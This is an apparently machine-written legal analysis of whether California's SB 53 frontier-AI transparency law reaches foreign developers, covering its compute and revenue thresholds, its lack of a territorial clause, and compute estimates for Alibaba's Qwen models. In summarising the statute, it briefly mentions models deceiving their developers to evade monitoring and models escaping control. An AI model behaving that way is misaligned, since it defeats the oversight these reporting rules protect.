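# Whether global revenue brings foreign AI developers under the large-developer duties of California's SB 53

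## What SB 53 requires, and of whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. No American state had directly regulated the developers of these models before. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

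On its wording alone, SB 53 can require a foreign developer with no office in California to publish a safety framework, because none of the conditions for coverage concerns location. A firm could have its headquarters, engineers and data centers outside the United States, and earn nearly all of its several billion dollars in annual revenue at home, and still owe the framework if it had trained a model large enough to fall under the law. It is harder to say whether a court would look beyond the wording, and the answer may differ from one duty to another.

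### Compute first, revenue second

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its definitions in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Coverage starts with the frontier model, a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large weather model would probably fall outside the definition. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the compute threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

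A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model. A person can therefore become a frontier developer when training begins, before releasing the model or having any customers or sales. The definition does not qualify the word "person", and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) paraphrases it as "anyone" who has trained or started to train such a model.

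A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if its own gross revenues and those of its affiliates added up to more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The test counts the whole group's revenues, from any line of business. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The section does not define "control", which matters for developers with a rich parent or founder. The definition also does not specify whether "revenues" means California revenues or worldwide revenues, though earlier California statutes with revenue thresholds offer some guidance on which reading a court would adopt.

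The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, so a foreign supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under SB 53. A start-up that has trained a frontier model with investors' money and earned $40 million in revenue is a frontier developer, but not a large one. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer can become a large developer, or stop being one, each January without training a new model. The law firm Freshfields describes the double threshold as a way to confine the law to a small number of developers, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which covers a much broader range of companies and AI systems.

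SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, copy or modify a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. Under this wording, a developer deploys a model if it sells access to it or posts its weights for anyone to download.

### What each tier owes

| Duty | Who owes it | What gives rise to it |
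|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer |
| Review the framework every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer |
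| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovering an incident |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban extends to statements about their frameworks | Making a statement |
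| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous reporting channel | Employing people who work on the risk of such incidents |

The law's main requirement is a frontier AI framework, in which the developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous,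 its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

Developers need only disclose whether and how they deal with these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing that September. California sets no standard for their answers, but a developer's departure from its own published framework is itself a violation.

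Three of the duties in the table are entity-level duties, meaning that they depend on what the firm is. A large frontier developer must have a framework, review it every year and submit summaries of its internal-use assessments, even if it has never released a model. It must send the summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. The committee's stated reason for asking about internal use, meaning use inside the company, was that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model reaches the public.

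The transparency report is due before or when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to third parties. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card or model card, which many developers already publish with new models, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

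A foreign firm can avoid the transparency report by not releasing a model, and it can at least argue that a release confined to its home market falls outside California's authority. Neither approach avoids the framework duty, which does not depend on a release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as focused on "deployment-stage obligations". That description fairly distinguishes the act from SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have imposed safety duties before training began. But it does not fit the framework duty, which covers unreleased weights and models that only the developer's own staff use.

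A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, not necessarily a Californian one, within 24 hours.

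### Who can be fined

Section 22757.15 imposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, on large frontier developers only. They incur it by failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so. Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the law has nothing on enforcement against these smaller developers. However, the whistleblower provisions let employees sue developers of either tier. Some summaries do not distinguish the tiers. Latham & Watkins, for example, attach the $1 million penalty to the obligations of "a frontier developer".

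The revenue threshold therefore determines both whether a foreign firm must publish a framework and whether the state can fine it for breaking any of the disclosure and reporting rules. According to the committee, late amendments to the bill raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer just above the threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause doesn't specify whether a framework that stays unpublished for a year is one violation or many.

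### A statute without a territorial clause

SB 53 has no territorial clause, the wording many state laws use to limit themselves to firms, models or conduct with a stated link to the state. It does not limit its coverage to developers that do business in California, and it specifies no location for "trained", "deploy" or "revenues". On its face, training a model in Hangzhou counts as training, and releasing one only to customers in Japan counts as deployment. The 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk could also be anywhere.

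SB 53 contains no phrase like the one in an existing California law on training data, which applies to generative AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use". The Legislature could have used that law as a model, since the official summary at the head of the bill describes it. SB 53 does limit its own application in two other ways, but neither is geographical: it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it. The nearest thing to a link with California is a rule in the whistleblower chapter about where one type of suit can be brought. An employee may seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the defendant "resides or transacts business".

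A lawyer for the state could reasonably argue that the Legislature knew how to tie an AI law to Californians and chose not to. The Legislature also provided that courts should construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". It found that some developers do not report enough voluntarily, so the government and the public need mandatory reporting by all who build frontier models. Foreign developers could easily frustrate that purpose, and a catastrophe that starts with a foreign model could harm Californians as badly as one that starts with a model built in San Francisco.

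The same text, however, also gives a foreign developer some support for arguing that it isn't covered. The findings begin with California's own companies and universities. The only finding that mentions Californians by name concerns the benefits they may gain from AI, such as better medicine and wildfire forecasting; the findings about danger refer to "the public". The redaction rules are stronger evidence. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets and computer systems, public safety or American national security, or to comply with "any federal or state law". The rules don't mention foreign law. A Chinese developer whose government forbade it to publish some detail could not cite that ban as a ground for redaction, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of American firms.

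The liberal-construction clause is also weaker than it looks, because it helps a court choose the broader meaning of an ambiguous word, and SB 53 has no wording on territory to interpret. When a statute is silent on territory, courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which the statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature meant it to. If that presumption applies here, the lack of a territorial clause may count against the state.

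The legislative record does little to settle whether the large-developer duties cover foreign companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the two tiers at length, as a way of placing the stricter duties on the developers with the most resources, but did not discuss territory. It listed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of frontier models, but it was using the term loosely and had not yet turned to the bill's definition. Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected that a revenue test would miss small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as the example. Their objection makes most sense if a Chinese developer with enough revenue would be covered. Still, a letter about company size from the bill's critics is poor evidence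 of what its supporters intended.

The yearly review of the definitions is also unlikely to bring a clarification. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. Its criteria include consistency with federal and international thresholds, simplicity, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. None concerns location, although the last could matter for privately held foreign companies, whose revenues are often hard to check from outside. The department can only recommend changes, and changing a definition takes a new statute.

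### How law firms have read the gap

Law firms began writing to their clients about SB 53 within days of its signing, and their notes differ on its geographic reach. Some include no geographic test. Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the firm Nelson Mullins, tell a company to add up its training compute and then its group revenue; if both exceed the thresholds, it is a large frontier developer. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), published in July, applies the same two criteria. These guides follow the text faithfully, but they do not raise the territorial question, so they are weak evidence that their writers considered a firm with no ties to California and concluded that it was covered.

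Other firms also consider a developer's ties to the Californian market. Crowell & Moring, in *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* (2025), note that nothing in the law explicitly limits it to developers based in California. They expect the state to try to enforce it against companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other businesses that have "sufficient contacts" with California. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes nearly the same prediction in nearly the same words. But contacts with a state are the usual measure of personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. A court can have that power over a company and still find that the statute does not apply to what the company did. Baker Botts also quote Governor Newsom's hope that California would offer a blueprint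 for AI policy "beyond our borders". He meant that other governments might copy the law, which has no bearing on whether it binds foreign developers.

Kilpatrick Townsend's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (2025) says the law reaches entities based elsewhere "if models are made available to users in California". The note cites no provision for this condition, and the act does not contain those words. The wording closely resembles the note's description, a few paragraphs later, of the training-data law, which does have such a condition. The condition would also fit poorly with SB 53's framework duty, which can arise before a model is available to anyone.

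Two notes indicate whom the law covers only by the companies they address. Morrison Foerster (2025) offered considerations for any company that "does business in California and develops foundation models". A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* is narrower, with advice for companies developing such models "in California". Neither explains its wording, and it would be a mistake to treat either phrase as a considered legal test. Taken literally, A&O Shearman's wording would exempt a San Francisco company from the law if it did its development work in Nevada, which nobody seems to have intended.

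Morrison Foerster returned to the subject in April 2026, when New York amended its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. That law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53, by contrast, "does not expressly restrict its scope to developers based in California", and infers that it "may have extraterritorial application". This is the most direct statement on the question in any of these notes, and its caution is justified. A law can cover developers based elsewhere without being extraterritorial in any meaningful sense. When California regulates what a Texan company sells to Californians, it is regulating business in California. The absence of an express restriction does not by itself show that SB 53 also covers a company that has trained its model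 abroad and sells nothing in the state.

The advice to the foreign firm with billions in revenue would therefore depend on whether it has users or customers in California, which the definitions don't mention. If Californians can sign up for its service, Crowell & Moring, Baker Botts and Kilpatrick Townsend would tell it to expect California to treat it as covered. If it has no users or customers there, the case that it must publish a framework rests mainly on the statute's text, with some support from Morrison Foerster's cautious remark. None of the firms cites a court decision for its view of the law's reach.

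## Earlier California laws with revenue thresholds: whether money earned abroad counts

SB 53's revenue threshold very probably counts money earned anywhere in the world. The California Legislature set it at "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" without specifying where the revenue must be earned. Three earlier sets of California laws also use revenue to identify large companies. One expressly counts worldwide receipts, and the officials who administer the other two have interpreted them to include revenue from outside the state. But all three contain wording that SB 53 lacks, and a foreign developer could argue from those differences that SB 53 doesn't count revenue earned abroad.

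### What the earlier laws count

The Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 requires companies to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. The Act, as printed in the California Legislature's *2020 California Code* (2020), uses the state tax code's definitions of "gross receipts" and "doing business in this state." According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it covers companies that call themselves retailers or manufacturers on their California tax returns, do business in California and have worldwide receipts above $100 million.

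The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives Californians rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. It can cover a company that handles enough personal data or has enough revenue. The revenue threshold started at $25 million and rises with inflation. Workplace Privacy Report gives the current figure as $26,625,000.

The climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261, date from 2023. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 253 and SB 53.

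| Law | Revenue test | Required link to California | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Chains Act | "annual worldwide gross receipts" over $100 million | Doing business in the state | Not excluded |
| Consumer Privacy Act | "annual gross revenues" over $25 million, adjusted for inflation | Doing business in the state | Not excluded |
| SB 253 | "total annual revenues" over $1 billion | Doing business in the state | Excluded unless formed under American law |
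| SB 261 | "total annual revenues" over $500 million | Doing business in the state | Excluded unless formed under American law |
| SB 53 | "annual gross revenues" over $500 million, with affiliates | None stated | Not excluded |

The "doing business" requirement is easy to meet. Under the climate rules, according to Goodwin's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), a company meets it if it trades for profit and either has its legal or commercial home in California or has sales there above a threshold. For 2025, the threshold was $757,070 or 25 percent of the company's total sales, whichever was less. A company with no office in the state can therefore qualify, as FBT Gibbons warns in *CARB’s New Climate-Disclosure Rule Drops Property and Payroll*.

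### How the regulators answered

While writing the first privacy regulations, the California Attorney General received ten written comments on whether the $25 million covered only revenue from Californians or revenue from everywhere. In *FSOR Appendix A*, a table of responses attached to the final statement of reasons for those regulations, the office replied that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) does "not limit the revenue threshold to revenue generated in California". It added that a regulation imposing such a limit would be "inconsistent with the CCPA". On that view, the act's text required the global reading, and the office had no discretion to change it.

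The California Attorney General did read a geographic limit into another of the Privacy Act's thresholds at the time, which counted the personal information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices. The definitions of "household" and "device" did not mention California, but the Attorney General thought it unreasonable to include households and devices with no connection to a Californian, because the act defines a consumer as a California resident. Nothing in the Privacy Act pointed to a similar limit for revenue, and the same is true of SB 53.

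These responses are not law. National Law Review noted that neither the statute nor the regulations specify whether revenue earned abroad counts. Stradling's *PrivacyMinded CCPA Insight* describes the statement of reasons as lacking legal force but useful for seeing how the enforcing office understands the act. That understanding still matters a good deal here because the same office has the sole power to sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The timing also helps the state, because the Legislature used the phrase "annual gross revenues" in SB 53 five years after the Attorney General had published this reading, and courts often presume that legislators who reuse a phrase know its official interpretation. That presumption is somewhat weaker here because the interpretation appears in a 332-page table of replies to comments.

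The California Privacy Protection Agency, which has since taken over most of the rulemaking, uses the same revenue threshold in its cybersecurity audit rules, effective January 2026. According to Workplace Privacy Report's summary, those rules count the personal information of 250,000 California consumers or households but do not specify where the revenue must be earned.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the climate laws, was slower to take a position. In July 2025 it said the laws would "potentially" apply to companies that exceed the thresholds but do most of their business outside California, depending on the company's circumstances and on how the agency drafted its rules (CARB, 2025). Akin's *CARB Publishes FAQs* reported that the agency was still asking the public whether revenue from outside the state should count.

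By December, CARB had proposed a regulation. Its *Public Hearing to Consider the Proposed California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2025) noted that neither climate statute defines "revenue" and borrowed the tax code's definition of gross receipts, from the same section that the Supply Chains Act uses. The definition covers amounts that federal tax law recognizes as income, gain or loss, or that "would be recognized if the transaction were in the United States". The quoted words would have no purpose if foreign transactions didn't count. The board adopted the regulation in February 2026, and Goodwin reads it as counting receipts from both inside and outside California. The May text, CARB's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), kept the definition. The agency later withdrew that package and submitted a revised one, which took effect on October 12, according to CARB's *California Corporate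 Greenhouse Gas Reporting and Climate-Related Financial Risk Disclosure Initial Regulation* (2026).

The climate rules are weaker evidence about SB 53 than the privacy response. CARB chose a workable definition for its own program, and did so only after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, so its choice can't show what legislators intended. It also had no need to consider foreign parent companies, because the climate laws cover only companies formed under American law. None of these readings comes from a court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, blocked enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025, but that case is about compelled speech, not revenue.

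### Testing the narrower reading

A foreign developer would first point out that the Legislature included the word "worldwide" in the Supply Chains Act in 2010 but left it out of SB 53 in 2025. Courts usually assume that a change of words signals a change of meaning, but that assumption is strongest within one statute or among statutes on the same subject, and these two laws cover different subjects. The Supply Chains Act also had a particular reason to include "worldwide". It borrows from tax law, which separates a company's California sales from its total sales, so a reader could have wondered which figure "gross receipts" meant. Even there the word may not have been necessary, since CARB later used the same tax definition without it and still counted receipts from everywhere.

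But the tax code's test for doing business expressly refers to sales in California, so the Legislature also knew how to limit a figure to the state, and it did not do so in SB 53. Because the bill's text includes neither "worldwide" nor "in California," a court would rely on the ordinary meaning of "revenue." Someone who asks for a car maker's annual revenue expects the total from its income statement, not the figure for a single state.

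The purpose of the threshold also supports counting revenue earned abroad. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and the findings mention sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue from customers abroad can fund as much safety testing as the same amount from customers in California. The phrase "well-resourced" appears in the instructions for updating the definition, not in the definition itself, so it can guide a court but can't override the text, which already supports the same reading. The California Legislature took a similar approach to size in 2010, when it declared a policy of getting information from "large retailers and manufacturers" and used worldwide receipts to determine which companies were large.

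A California-only figure would also exempt companies that the Legislature plainly had in mind. A San Francisco developer with $3 billion in worldwide revenue, $360 million (12 percent) of it from Californians, would not need a framework. This reading would also be awkward to apply and would fit badly with the yearly review, which is meant to favor simple tests that outsiders can verify. Listed companies publish their total revenue, but few publish their California revenue, and calculating it requires rules that SB 53 doesn't contain. For example, if a Texan company buys access to a model through a reseller in Seattle for its staff in Los Angeles, it isn't obvious where the developer earned the money.

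The "doing business" condition gives the foreign developer a better argument. In the earlier laws, revenue measures a company's size, and a separate condition ties the company to California. The California Attorney General relied on this distinction when a commenter complained about the treatment of out-of-state businesses, answering that coverage under the Privacy Act depends on whether a company "does business in the State of California", not on where it is located. SB 53 has no such condition. A foreign developer could therefore argue that the revenue test must establish the connection to California, which it can do only if it counts California revenue alone.

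The $500 million threshold would be a very strange measure of a company's ties to California. It is about 660 times the sales figure in the climate rules' test for doing business in the state. If only California revenue counted, a developer selling $400 million a year to Californians would, implausibly, have too little connection with the state. The threshold also couldn't supply a link to California for the act as a whole, because smaller frontier developers owe transparency and incident reports whatever their revenue. SB 53's lack of a doing-business test may well be a reason for a court to limit the act's reach in some other way, but it is a poor reason to give "revenues" an unusual meaning.

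### A developer with $510 million

Suppose a foreign developer with no affiliates has trained a frontier model, and last year it earned $480 million in its home country and $30 million in California. Its total revenue of $510 million exceeds the $500 million threshold, so it is a large frontier developer if revenue earned abroad counts. If only California revenue counts, it falls below the threshold and is subject to neither the large-developer duties nor the civil penalty.

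The other laws are clearer about the same company. SB 261 would not apply to it because it was formed abroad, even though its $30 million in California sales is about 40 times the climate rules' threshold for doing business in the state. It would meet the Privacy Act's revenue test on either reading, because those sales alone exceed $26,625,000.

Using the $480 million to decide whether the developer is large is different from regulating the business that produced it, because SB 53 doesn't tax those sales, set their prices or forbid any of them. California's tax system already makes heavier use of foreign figures, and the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed the state to consider a corporate group's worldwide income when calculating state tax.

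The framework duty affects what a foreign developer does in its home country, because the developer must follow its own framework wherever its engineers work. Choosing between the two revenue figures doesn't settle whether California can require that of a foreign company. A foreign developer with $600 million in California sales would be large under either figure, and it would still have to follow its framework abroad.

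### Counting the money

SB 53 does not define "revenues", and it does not direct an agency to write a definition, as CARB did for the climate laws. The tax definition in the climate rules is broader than the usual accounting definition. Goodwin advises companies to include income from outside their main operations and the full price of property they sell, without subtracting what they paid for it. The choice of definition can decide whether a developer near SB 53's $500 million threshold is covered. A developer with $420 million in sales that also sold a data center for $120 million could have $540 million in gross receipts, while its income statement showed revenue of $420 million. Since SB 53 doesn't refer to the tax code, the income statement figure is the more natural one to use.

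SB 53 sets its revenue threshold in dollars but doesn't specify an exchange rate. A developer with revenue of 3.6 billion yuan has $507 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar and $493 million at 7.3. The average rate for the year is the most defensible choice, because the revenue came in throughout the year and companies commonly translate their income statements that way. If the December 31 rate were used, whether a company must have a framework could depend on one day's trading.

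SB 53's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, whereas the climate rules use fiscal years. A company whose fiscal year runs from April to March would have to add up its quarterly figures by calendar year. Suppose it earned $460 million in the year to March 2026, including $125 million in the last quarter, and another $410 million from April to December. Its latest annual report would show $460 million, but its revenue for calendar 2026 would be $535 million, making it a large developer in 2027.

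The company might not know on January 1 that it has crossed the revenue threshold, because closing the books takes weeks. SB 53 has no grace period for a developer that has just crossed it. Commenters raised a similar problem with the Privacy Act's threshold during the first privacy rulemaking, and the California Attorney General postponed addressing it.

**Sales between group companies.** SB 53 counts the gross revenues that a developer "together with its affiliates collectively had". If an AI laboratory sells $400 million to outside customers, and a sister company sells $60 million of cloud computing to outsiders and $90 million to the laboratory, their separate accounts add up to $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which cancel out sales within the group, give $460 million. "Collectively" favors the lower figure, because sales within the group bring in no money from outside it. "Gross"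 normally means only that a company doesn't subtract its costs, so it gives little support to the higher figure.

The same difficulty has arisen under the climate rules. Pollo Moo (2026), writing for the California Retailers Association, asked CARB to exclude sales between companies in the same group from gross receipts. LexBlog complained that the regulation did not directly explain how to determine revenue for parents and subsidiaries that file taxes together. Under its guidance, CARB generally tests each company separately, but adds subsidiaries' receipts to the parent's when they file California taxes as a single business. SB 53 doesn't allow that compromise because it requires affiliates' revenue to be included.

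CARB uses the lower of a company's revenues from its last two fiscal years, so that a one-off event such as a property sale does not move companies in and out of the program. SB 53 uses revenue from only one year. The table tracks a hypothetical developer that earned $450 million in 2025 and whose fiscal year matches the calendar year.

| Year | Revenue in the year before | Large developer under SB 53? | Over $500 million on CARB's two-year test? |
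|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $520 million | Yes | No |
| 2028 | $470 million | No | No |
| 2029 | $540 million | Yes | No |
| 2030 | $560 million | Yes | Yes |

In 2028 this developer would no longer have to maintain a framework, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to keep the old one online. Like any frontier developer, it would still have to report critical safety incidents. If it had redacted its published documents, it would also have to keep the unredacted information for five years. It would gain little by taking the old framework down, because a year later it would need a compliant one again.

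## Alibaba: a large foreign group tested against the compute and revenue thresholds

Alibaba Group, the Chinese owner of the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites, also runs a large cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen family of AI models. In its annual report to American securities regulators, Alibaba (2026) reported revenue of 1,023.67 billion yuan, or $148.4 billion, for the year to March 31, 2026. That is about 297 times SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, so the fiscal years and exchange rates that could decide a smaller firm's status make no difference. If only California revenue counted, which is unlikely, Alibaba would need to earn only about 0.34% of its revenue in the state to pass the threshold.

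That revenue matters only if a company in the group is also a frontier developer. A company would qualify with one model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Estimating the compute behind Qwen4-Max

Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on November 16, 2026, is the obvious model to test against the compute threshold. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but activates only 71 billion of them at a time. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) calls this design a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model runs for each request. Neither article gives the training compute or the amount of training data, so any estimate has to assume one of them.

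The usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Inactive parameters do no work on that token, so the formula leaves them out. For Qwen4-Max to reach the compute threshold, Alibaba would have needed:

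10^26 ÷ (6 × 7.1 × 10^10) ≈ 2.35 × 10^14 tokens

Qwen4-Max would have needed 235 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, which seems unlikely given the estimates for an older Qwen model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations. All 72 billion of that model's parameters are active, so it uses almost exactly as much compute per token as Qwen4-Max. The formula therefore implies that it was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, a thirteenth of what Qwen4-Max would have needed. If Alibaba used 40 trillion tokens for Qwen4-Max, a little over twice the older model's total, training would have taken 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the threshold. Even 100 trillion tokens would bring the total to only 4.3 × 10^25.

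Later training could raise the total, because SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have had to use another 8.3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, nearly five times the 1.7 × 10^25 in the original run. That would be an unusual division of training compute, though outsiders can't rule it out. The formula also omits the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, which can be substantial for a model that accepts a million tokens in one prompt. Deutscher describes two features of Qwen4-Max that reduce this computation.

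Using all 2.4 trillion of Qwen4-Max's parameters in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 34. The model would then cross the threshold at just 7 trillion tokens, which Alibaba has almost certainly exceeded.

Qwen4-Max's predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, was probably closer to the compute threshold at any given amount of training data. According to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Qwen4-Max activates 25 percent fewer parameters per token, which implies about 95 billion for the older model. Qwen3.8-Max would still have needed about 176 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba told shareholders in May 2026 that it had released three updates to the Qwen family in three months. If each update added training to the same underlying model, the compute for all of them counts toward the threshold. Qwen4-Max has a new architecture, so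 its compute count probably started from zero.

On this evidence, Alibaba probably isn't a frontier developer yet, but it is spending enough on AI that this could change. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put the combined AI capital spending of Alibaba and its rival Tencent at about 120 billion yuan in one quarter. Alibaba also planned to raise HK$80 billion for AI by selling new shares. It could become a frontier developer at the start of a training run, months before anyone outside the company knew of the model.

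### How much the public estimates can prove

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Only two, both from American companies, have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. The list includes models from China's ByteDance and France's Mistral, but none from Alibaba or the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot.

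Absence from the list is weaker evidence for Alibaba than it would be for ByteDance. Epoch reviewed ByteDance's recent releases exhaustively because it knew the company had enough hardware for large-scale training. It looked only briefly at most other developers and searched leaderboards for strong models it might have missed. The list also predates every model released in 2026.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimates for all three named Chinese models were too high. DeepSeek-V2's was too high by a factor of 4.6. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, nearly double the true figure, which placed the model above 10^25 when its true compute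 was below it. A score-based estimate of 2 × 10^26 for a future Qwen model would therefore be weak evidence that Alibaba had crossed California's threshold.

The table lists Epoch's figures alongside journalists' reports on newer models. The size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, and 虎嗅网 reports ByteDance's ambitions. The last column applies the formula to these models, assuming they activate the same share of their parameters as Qwen4-Max, about 3 percent. The true share could easily be different.

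| Developer | Epoch AI's figure for an earlier model | Newer or planned model | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B: 7.9 × 10^24 | Qwen4-Max: 2.4 trillion parameters | 235 trillion |
| Moonshot | None above 10^25 | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion parameters | About 200 trillion |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25 | Reported aim of 5 to 10 trillion parameters | About 110 trillion at the smaller size, 56 trillion at the larger |
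| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2: 1.0 × 10^24 | – | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | – | – |

ByteDance looks like the foreign developer most likely to cross the threshold soon. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about three times the data that Qwen-2.5 72B apparently used, which is within reach for a company of ByteDance's size. DeepSeek and Moonshot are more constrained. As 虎嗅网 points out, they have no mature business whose profits could pay for computing power, so they depend on investors and model sales.

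### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Anthropic made an exception in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

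*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. That makes the figure broadly comparable with SB 53's. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the disclosure doesn't suggest that the company falls outside the law.

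If Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, a Chinese model that nearly matches Claude on tests need not have used more, so its scores are not good evidence that SB 53 covers its developer. Firms with less computing power have even more reason to look for efficient methods. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers do. If so, a less efficient competitor could cross the threshold with a weaker model than Claude, provided it could get enough chips.

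Few foreign developers, if any, therefore seem to meet the compute test today, however much they earn. If the threshold were lower, more would quickly meet it. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

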